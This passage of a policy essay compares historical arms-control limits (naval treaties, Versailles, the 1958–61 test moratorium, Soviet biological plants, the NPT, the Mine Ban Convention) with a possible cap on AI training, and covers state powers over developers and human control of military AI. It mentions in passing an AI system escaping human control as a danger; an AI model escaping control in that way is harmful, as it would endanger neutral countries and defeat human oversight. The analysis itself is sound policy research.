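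General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, used this rule to Germany's advantage. Because his men served for so long, the army could train many of them to do a superior's job. The small force could later supply the officers and sergeants for a much larger one.

Under secret arrangements with the Soviet Union, Germany had its men practice with the forbidden weapons there. Airmen trained at Lipetsk from 1925 to 1933, and tank officers near Kazan from 1929 to 1933. Only about 120 fighter pilots and a few dozen tank officers took part, but they could test prototypes, write manuals and teach others.

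Germany kept its submarine designers at work in a similar way. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design firm in the Netherlands, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, with secret support from the German navy. It sold designs to foreign governments, and German engineers and crews took part in the trials. A small submarine that a Finnish yard launched in 1933 was the prototype for Germany's first new type. Foreign orders kept the German designers in practice, whereas the Americans who later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, had no such customers.

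This preparation explains why the first new German submarine appeared so quickly. The navy had parts ready before it announced anything, and a yard in Kiel began assembling U-1 on 11 February 1935. Hitler openly repudiated the military limits of Versailles on 16 March. U-1 was afloat by 15 June, three days before Britain signed a naval agreement that gave it legal cover by allowing Germany a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage, with a higher share for submarines. U-1 entered service on 29 June, 11 days after the signing and 138 days after assembly began.

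Germany started building submarines quickly but had only 57 when war began in September 1939, and many were too small for long operations in the Atlantic. The army grew faster, from ten divisions under the treaty to about a hundred on mobilisation in 1939. That growth still took more than four years after Hitler announced conscription, and longer if the earlier unannounced expansion is included.

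Dodge and Hochberg, like the former inspector David Kay, blame a lack of political will for the failure to act on German violations, and the British record supports them. British officials began to discuss Germany as a potential enemy in 1933, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, but disarmament remained an aim of British foreign policy until 1935, and the government did not plan for a land war in Europe until spring 1939. Germany gained several years from this delay in deciding. In the formula for the cheater's time alone, the rival's delay in deciding can matter more than its delay in noticing.

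Still, the treaty had some effect. In early 1933 Germany had almost no modern tanks or bombers, and a determined French and British response could have stopped it. The limit gave the governments it was supposed to protect more time to act, but they wasted much of it.

### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. The halt was informal, had no inspectors, and left every warhead, laboratory and test site in place. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States no longer felt bound by it, but he promised notice before any new test. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

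At a meeting in July 1961, as a crisis built over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that nuclear tests would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected in a note, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. The government announced the resumption at the end of August and carried out the first new test on 1 September. It conducted more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at around 50 megatons.

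Preparations almost certainly took longer than the about seven weeks suggested by the date of the July meeting. President Kennedy later said that they had gone on in secret for many months. His account could be consistent with the meeting if laboratories and test sites began work before Khrushchev told the scientists of his decision.

The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September 1961, two weeks after the first Soviet test. It resumed atmospheric testing on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union had. Part of that delay was political, as Kennedy ordered preparations in November but waited until March to approve the tests in case the two countries could still agree on a treaty. The first test came less than eight weeks after he announced his decision.

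Kennedy explained his reasoning in a televised address on 2 March 1962, saying that the experience had taught Americans "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He said the government had studied the idea and found it impossible. Keeping staff on standby would also be a serious problem for an AI reserve in countries where engineers can change jobs whenever they like.

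The Soviet Union gained a few months of test data that the United States did not have, but the military balance hardly changed. The United States still had many times as many warheads, and the 50-megaton bomb was too heavy to be a practical weapon. In August 1963 the three powers agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The American military chiefs would support the treaty only with safeguards that included strong laboratories, continued underground testing and the ability to resume tests in the atmosphere. Despite Kennedy's doubts, the government agreed to maintain this reserve to win support for the treaty.

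### Soviet plants for biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons and then expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place under Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug and vaccine business and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Planners relied partly on stored weapons and partly on factories that could switch to military production if war threatened. Some of these factories made ordinary products in peacetime.

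The best-known figures come from Ken Alibek, who directed a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), and his other accounts describe a network of plants on standby for mobilisation orders. The usual figure for Stepnogorsk's wartime capacity is 300 tonnes of anthrax in about 220 days, though it rests largely on his account.

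There are reasons to be cautious about the figure. It is a planned capacity, and the plant never produced anything like that amount. It covers a whole period of production and doesn't show when the first usable weapons would have been ready, or whether transport and supplies would have held up in a war. Alibek also built a second career in biological defence, where a large Soviet threat made his knowledge more valuable.

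Other evidence confirms that the programme was large. An accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American officials who visited Stepnogorsk in 1995 found a very large plant, which the United States later paid to dismantle. But the buildings and equipment they saw can't establish how quickly the plant would have worked. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, relies heavily on interviews because Russia has kept the main military sites and their records closed.

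The Soviet Union never used the plants in a war, and it gained little from them because a secret reserve can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 and suffered no visible military loss. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only when he toured former American sites in December 1991. Mutual inspections might have removed one motive for the Soviet programme, though its managers would also have had budgets and careers to defend.

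### Poison gas in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession. Countries therefore entered the Second World War with legal stocks and kept adding to them. Germany and Britain each accumulated tens of thousands of tonnes of poison gas, and the United States more than 100,000. Only Germany had nerve agents, including about 12,000 tonnes of tabun. A comparable AI limit would restrict use but leave the capability ready for war.

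In World War II, neither side used poison gas on a significant scale on the battlefields of Europe, though the Nazis murdered people with it in extermination camps throughout much of the war. Historians disagree about why armies held back.

Fear of retaliation is the most common explanation for why Germany and the Allies largely avoided using gas in combat during the Second World War. In May 1942 Churchill warned that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a broader threat in June 1943. German leaders also believed, wrongly, that the Allies had nerve agents. The United States kept mustard gas close to the front to retaliate if attacked. In December 1943 German bombers unknowingly hit a ship carrying some of it at Bari in Italy, and the leak killed dozens of people.

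Wars elsewhere also suggest that the ability to retaliate protected countries from gas attacks more than the Geneva Protocol did. Italy had ratified the protocol but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had not ratified it, used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas.

Gas was also awkward to use. An advancing army had to cross the ground it had contaminated, soldiers had masks, and the German army depended on horses that were hard to protect. Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that habits inside armed forces also mattered, because officers who had never made gas part of their way of fighting did not press for it. But Britain planned to use gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, so its restraint depended on Germany not invading.

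Richard Price gives more weight to moral revulsion in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). The Pacific war offers some support for his view. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American cities, and the United States still did not use gas, although some officers proposed it. Roosevelt had found gas abhorrent. But habit and military doubts could also explain much of that restraint, and by August the United States had a more powerful weapon, the atomic bomb.

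More than one of these explanations can be true. The ban was easier to respect when states expected little advantage from gas, and the threat of retaliation reduced that advantage further. This is the best historical evidence that states at war can observe a limit while holding large stocks of the banned weapon, but it concerns a weapon that many generals did not want.

### How far the cases apply to AI

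| Case | What the limit covered | What remained | Time to restore or use it | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan under the naval treaties | Battleships, large cruisers, carriers | Cruisers and tenders built for conversion | About a year for two of the three carriers | Japan at first, then the United States |
| Britain under the naval treaties | The same | Shipyards; less than a third of armour capacity | About four years from laying down to the first new battleship | Rivals that could build or adapt faster |
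| Germany under Versailles | Army size, tanks, aircraft, submarines | Trained leaders, designers, practice abroad | 138 days for one submarine; over four years for a mass army | Germany, for several years |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests | Warheads, laboratories, test sites | American tests: two weeks underground, nearly eight months in the atmosphere | The Soviet Union, slightly |
| Soviet biological weapons | Development, production and possession | Secret plants | 220 days claimed for full output; never tried | Nobody clearly |
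| Gas in the Second World War | Use | Large stocks | None needed | Both sides avoided gas attacks |

The table could easily mislead. Four of the six cases end in the same war, so they are not independent evidence. Hitler's Germany and imperial Japan might have broken any limit, because they wanted to overturn the existing order. Writers on arms control also discuss famous failures more often than uneventful successes, such as the 1817 agreement between the United States and Britain that limited warships on the Great Lakes. The two countries never fought another war, so adding cases like this would make limits look more durable without showing what happens when war is close.

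The entries in the last column depend on the date chosen for judging the outcome. Japan had gained in 1941 but was losing badly by 1944. Nobody can know what would have happened without the Washington treaty, either. Britain might have kept its armour plants, but it would also have faced larger American and Japanese fleets and higher costs.

Unlike these weapons, AI has a civilian market. British armour plants decayed because armour had no other buyers, whereas companies would keep paying for data centres throughout a freeze. Most AI hardware should therefore survive at least as well as the shipyards did. The skill of running the largest training projects would have no lawful use under a cap, so it is closer to the skill of making heavy gun mountings.

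The ease of copying AI models matters even more. U-1 was one small submarine, and Germany had to build each of the other 56 separately. A state that completed a forbidden training run could copy the resulting model to every suitable data centre within days. In the older cases, years passed between the first forbidden weapon and a useful number of them, which gave rivals time to respond. With AI, the gap would probably be days or weeks, depending on how many chips were free.

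A freeze with a known end date would also encourage preparation for its end. Japan was designing its Yamato-class battleships by 1934 and began building the first in 1937, less than a year after the treaties expired. Finke sees a similar danger in a fixed-term AI agreement, because developers who were confident that governments would not renew it could spend the last months preparing for larger projects. The limit might therefore have to cover preparations too, which would make it harder to enforce. He also reviewed eight treaties and treaty systems, including the Washington treaty, and found that none set specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly covered how a single state could leave.

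The restraint over gas may be the hardest precedent to repeat with AI, partly because few generals wanted gas and many already want better AI. Soldiers also usually know when they are under gas attack, so each side could tell whether the other was keeping the rule and threaten to retaliate if it wasn't. But an army that used a forbidden model to plan an offensive or find software flaws might leave no trace that its enemy could recognise.

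## Whether a limit still binds once war begins

Negotiators could agree from the start that a cap on AI training would end when fighting began. The nearest precedent is the American interpretation that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 would stop applying in wartime. That interpretation has lasted for more than half a century, although the treaty's text contains no such exception.

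### The American reading of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear powers promise in Article I of the NPT not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and the other members promise in Article II not to receive them. But the United States had sent its first nuclear weapons to Europe in 1954 and had thousands there by 1960, many of them meant for its allies' aircraft and missiles. Under this arrangement, called nuclear sharing, Americans kept custody of the warheads in peacetime while allied crews trained to deliver them. If the President released the weapons in a war, a pilot from a country without nuclear weapons might drop an American bomb. Handing over the weapons in this way looks like a breach of both articles.

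The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), Washington and Moscow reached an understanding between 1964 and 1966 that left NATO's arrangements alone but denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes the final talks. In September 1966 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, suggested that the treaty deal only with what it prohibited. Both sides also agreed that the treaty would not govern control of nuclear weapons in a general war, when "all bets are off".

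West German officials asked 12 questions to find out exactly what Moscow had accepted. The Americans reduced these to four and wrote answers for all the NATO allies. According to the third answer, stationing American weapons in an allied country involved no transfer "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". At that point the treaty "would no longer be controlling". In April 1967 the chief American negotiator gave the answers to his Soviet counterpart, who took them without comment. Soviet diplomats never raised them during the rest of the negotiations.

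The US government had hoped for this silence. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had told colleagues that they could hardly pretend to have a treaty if the two governments publicly contradicted each other on a crucial point. The answers entered the record of the Senate's ratification hearings on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature.

Some objections concern that timing. Dozens of governments signed on the first day, before the United States had made its reading public, and the text they signed has no exception for war. At the 1985 NPT review conference, the members jointly spoke of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons "under any circumstances", which critics read as rejecting the American view. *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025), from the Russian institute PIR Center, notes that nuclear sharing became a prominent issue only after the Cold War.

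Russia accused NATO of violating the treaty at the 2015 review conference, though its complaint concerned peacetime training and planning rather than a transfer in war. The complaint is weaker now that Russia has trained Belarusian crews and, since 2023, has said it keeps nuclear weapons in Belarus. Alberque argues that the negotiating record refutes the complaint. He headed NATO's arms control section when he wrote, although he presented the views as his own, and the record he relies on is largely American. Officials were less certain at the time. In a March 1967 briefing paper from the National Security Archive, the answer to whether Moscow might later read the treaty differently begins "We can never be sure".

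The two governments also left the trigger vague. In private they spoke of general or nuclear war, but the published answer refers to any decision to go to war and doesn't specify whose decision counts. An AI agreement with the same wording might lapse over a border skirmish, or because one party declared war on a small neighbour. Negotiators could define the trigger more narrowly, for instance as an armed attack by one party on another. Even then, a government that wanted to resume training might provoke or stage such an attack.

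The precedent supports a wartime exception for ready stock better than one for reconstitution. The American reading permits the release of weapons that already exist, and only after the peace the treaty was supposed to protect has failed. An agreement that let armies use their stored models in war would work in much the same way, but one that also let them train stronger models might produce the system it was meant to prevent.

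### Bans that apply in any circumstances

Other negotiators tried to rule out any wartime exception. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never "in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire the weapons it covers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a similar phrase, "under any circumstances", and also bans using the weapons and making military preparations to use them.

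The drafters had in mind the Geneva Protocol, which many countries had joined while reserving the right to retaliate with gas or to use it against an enemy outside the protocol. Those reservations had turned a ban on use into a ban on first use, which gave every member a reason to keep a stockpile. Under the newer wording, a country cannot justify using the weapons on the grounds that war has begun, that the enemy used them first, or that the enemy never joined.

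To get this result, President George H. W. Bush in May 1991 dropped the US negotiating demand to keep about 2 per cent of its chemical stockpile until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the convention. He also promised that, once the convention was in force, the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. The country could do without them because its forces had just won a war against Iraq without using them and it also had nuclear weapons. A government asked to give up its best AI models would have no obvious substitute.

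A state can violate even a strictly worded treaty. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. A treaty that uses the word "never" can also allow its members to leave. The table compares the rules in five treaties, including the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear power has joined.

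| Treaty | Wording on war | Notice to withdraw | If a state is in an armed conflict when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None | 3 months | No special rule |
| Biological Weapons Convention | "in any circumstances" | 3 months | No special rule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | "under any circumstances" | 90 days | No special rule |
| Mine Ban Convention | "under any circumstances" | 6 months | Must comply until the conflict ends |
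| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | "under any circumstances" | 12 months | Must comply until the conflict ends |

### What the law of treaties would allow

All the treaties in the table except the Mine Ban Convention let a member leave only if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The member makes this judgement itself, though others may reject it. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993, suspended it a day before it took effect, and announced in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, even though the United Nations, as Finke notes, doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

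A government at war could easily cite an extraordinary event as grounds for withdrawing from the treaty. It would mainly object to the notice period, which would be three months under a clause like the NPT's, four under Finke's proposal and twelve under the MIRI draft. The 145-day training run on 100,000 chips could lawfully start only after that period, and the war might be over by then.

A state might then look for a faster way out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties. China is a party, and the United States has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. Article 62 lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations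 they have left to perform.

Courts apply the rule on changed circumstances narrowly. In 1997 Hungary told the International Court of Justice that the end of communism and new environmental knowledge justified abandoning a treaty on Danube dams. The court rejected the argument and said the rule applies only in exceptional cases.

War would give a country only a weak argument for using Article 62 to leave an AI training cap. If the two rivals had bargained over what each could keep for a war, neither could easily claim not to have foreseen one. Finke thinks Article 62 would more likely apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But the same objection would apply if the negotiators had read his paper, because they would have foreseen that possibility too.

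A state would have a better legal argument for suspending the cap if its rival had cheated. Article 60 lets a party suspend a treaty in response to a serious violation, and it has a special rule for treaties in which one party's violation radically changes the position of all the others. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a training cap would probably qualify. The case for a reserve depends on the threat to resume training, and that threat would have some legal basis if the state making it could show that its rival had broken the cap first.

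The Vienna Convention deliberately leaves open what happens to treaties when war breaks out. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, addressed this in draft articles that it finished in 2011. The articles are not binding, though governments and courts may treat parts of them as a statement of existing law. Under the articles, an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty, even between enemies. If the treaty has its own rules for wartime, those apply. Otherwise, whether it stays in force depends on factors such as its subject, purpose and number of members, and the size and length of the war.

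An annex lists kinds of treaty that would normally continue in wartime, such as those on human rights, the environment and the conduct of war, but it does not list arms control as such. Lawyers defending a training cap could compare it to an environmental treaty, because a system that escaped human control would harm neutral countries as well as the two at war. An army's lawyers could reply that the cap limits military power like any other arms treaty, and that nobody expects such limits to survive a war between the parties.

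The draft articles would also let a state acting in lawful self-defence suspend a treaty as far as it conflicts with that defence, but would not let an aggressor suspend one if doing so would benefit it. Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves. The UN Security Council could decide between them, except that China and the United States can each veto its decisions. In practice each government would decide for itself whether it was entitled to suspend the treaty, and a well-drafted treaty would mainly affect how allies and neutral countries judged that decision.

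### The Mine Ban Convention under pressure

The Mine Ban Convention is a recent test of such rules. It forbids members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines, which a person's step can set off. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it must comply until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to prevent a country from leaving just when it was most tempted to lay mines.

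In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined and had mined large areas of Ukraine. Finland announced in April that it also planned to leave.

| Country | Notice received by the UN | Withdrawal in force |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
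| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five left lawfully and in peacetime. The wartime rule gave them a reason to hurry, since a country that waited for an invasion could not have left until the war ended. An AI agreement with the same rule could likewise lead governments to give notice in the first serious crisis. But notice is public, so the rival would at least learn of the danger before any forbidden training began, which it would not if the state cheated in secret.

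Ukraine was already at war, so it could not withdraw from the mine-ban convention. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that its circumstances had changed fundamentally since it joined. Several members objected that the convention allows no suspension and that its rule against wartime withdrawal exists for exactly this case, but Ukraine did not change course. The United States, which is not a member, had approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024, when the convention still clearly applied there. Ukraine has a stronger claim to self-defence than almost any state is likely to have, though, and a mine is much less dangerous to outsiders than an uncontrollable AI system.

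New production took longer than the legal exit. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. In the summer of 2025, Finnish and Lithuanian officials said manufacturing could begin in 2026, and that December Poland's deputy defence minister said Polish production would start once the withdrawal took effect. On those plans, the first new mines would come about a year after the first recommendation to leave. Mines are simple to make, and the Polish manufacturer Belma already produced anti-tank mines. The convention permits these, much as a training cap would permit ordinary data centres.

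Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the convention. More than 150 other countries also remain members, but few of them expect a Russian invasion. The withdrawals therefore show how well the convention holds among countries that fear a particular war, and such countries would be the main parties to an agreement between the United States and China.

### What governments could compel from developers

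A lawful exit from the agreement would free a government to resume training, but in the United States private companies own most of the models and data centres. The main American law for directing those companies is the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress has to renew periodically. Its first title lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and make companies accept defence contracts and fill them before other orders. A cloud company might have to put military work ahead of work for its civilian customers, and a developer might have to run an existing model for the army. Another title lets the government fund new capacity through loans and guaranteed purchases.

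The Act can also compel information. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require reports from developers that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, a rule that Trump revoked in January 2025. A government with similar reports would know which developer could restart large-scale training soonest.

It is much less clear whether the government could make a developer retrain a model or hand over the weights. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject an order for a service it does not perform, or from a buyer that refuses its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that it has never sold a model without safeguards, and the government could answer that it wants the same model with a filter switched off. The Supreme Court has also limited wartime seizures by the president, ruling in 1952 that President Truman needed authority from Congress to take over steel mills to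 prevent a strike during the Korean War.

None of these powers would clearly override a training cap that Congress had enacted. A president who wanted a training run above the cap would probably have to suspend the agreement and get Congress to amend the statute, or claim emergency powers and risk a lawsuit. In a major war, Congress might amend the statute within days.

China's laws give the state more scope. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the national legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation and the president issues the order. The authorities may then requisition civilian equipment and facilities, and owners must comply but can claim compensation. A revision of the National Defence Law that took effect in 2021 allows mobilisation when the country's territory, security or "development interests" are under threat. Even without mobilisation, the National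 Security Law of 2015 requires organisations and citizens to support the security services and the armed forces, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires them to help with intelligence work.

The mobilisation law also makes most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 liable for service in support of military operations, which could plausibly include running a data centre. The Defense Production Act gives the President no such power over engineers, who could resign. Kennedy's complaint that a free society cannot keep its scientists on standby would therefore apply more to an American reserve of AI developers than to a Chinese one. But these laws set out only what officials may demand, and a researcher working under orders may be less useful than a willing one.

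### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department tested the limits of American power over a developer. Anthropic had won a defence contract worth up to $200 million the previous July, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted permission for every lawful use. Its officials said that they had no plans for either, but that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

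Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it, or label it a supply-chain risk, which would restrict its business with the military and defence contractors. In a public statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei refused to drop the two restrictions. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also said the threats contradicted each other, since the department was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

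The government chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that night. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and according to press reports, American forces used Claude in the operation despite the order. Apparently, an army can't immediately stop using a model it has built into its work.

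Anthropic sued in two courts in March. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The federal appeals court in Washington, which was considering a separate legal basis for the label, refused in April to suspend the label. The judges gave more weight to avoiding interference in how the military obtained AI during an active conflict than to preventing financial harm to one company.

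The dispute shows how war can change the way a government treats a private limit, but it is weak evidence about a treaty. Anthropic's restrictions were terms in a contract that the government could decline to sign, and the government had other suppliers. In a treaty, the government would be restricting itself. The threat to use the Defense Production Act also went untested, so nobody learned whether a court would have let the department force Anthropic to change its model.

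### Limits on use in wartime

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about how AI models may be used, not how they are developed. A state could obey a cap on training throughout a war and still use the models it already had however it liked. A rule that people must approve every attack matters most in war, so a clause suspending it when war began would defeat its purpose.

The United States and China have avoided detailed rules on military AI, even non-binding ones. Neither signed a declaration that 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed in February 2026, according to Asia Financial. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The declaration is not binding, and it asks signatories to share information only where national security permits. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a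 "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but fear limiting themselves more than their adversaries do. The United States had endorsed a modest "blueprint for action" at an earlier summit, so its refusal to sign was a step back.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi did at least affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, though neither government gave up anything it was known to want. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that China's official summary also included the point about human control.

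The broader understanding of November 2026 has a weaker basis. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, so the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's television interview. The Straits Times quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that chose its own target in a battle already under way would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

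The Chinese account is vaguer still. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

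Researchers from both countries had suggested more precise terms that September. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two armies can't use the same phrase for different degrees of autonomy. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, though Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing crisis line when a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

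Even an agreed definition would be hard to apply in combat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations unless the rules specify which decisions people must make. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day, each after a few seconds' thought, is still involved in every decision, and an enemy could not tell from the strikes whether the officer had thought about them at all.
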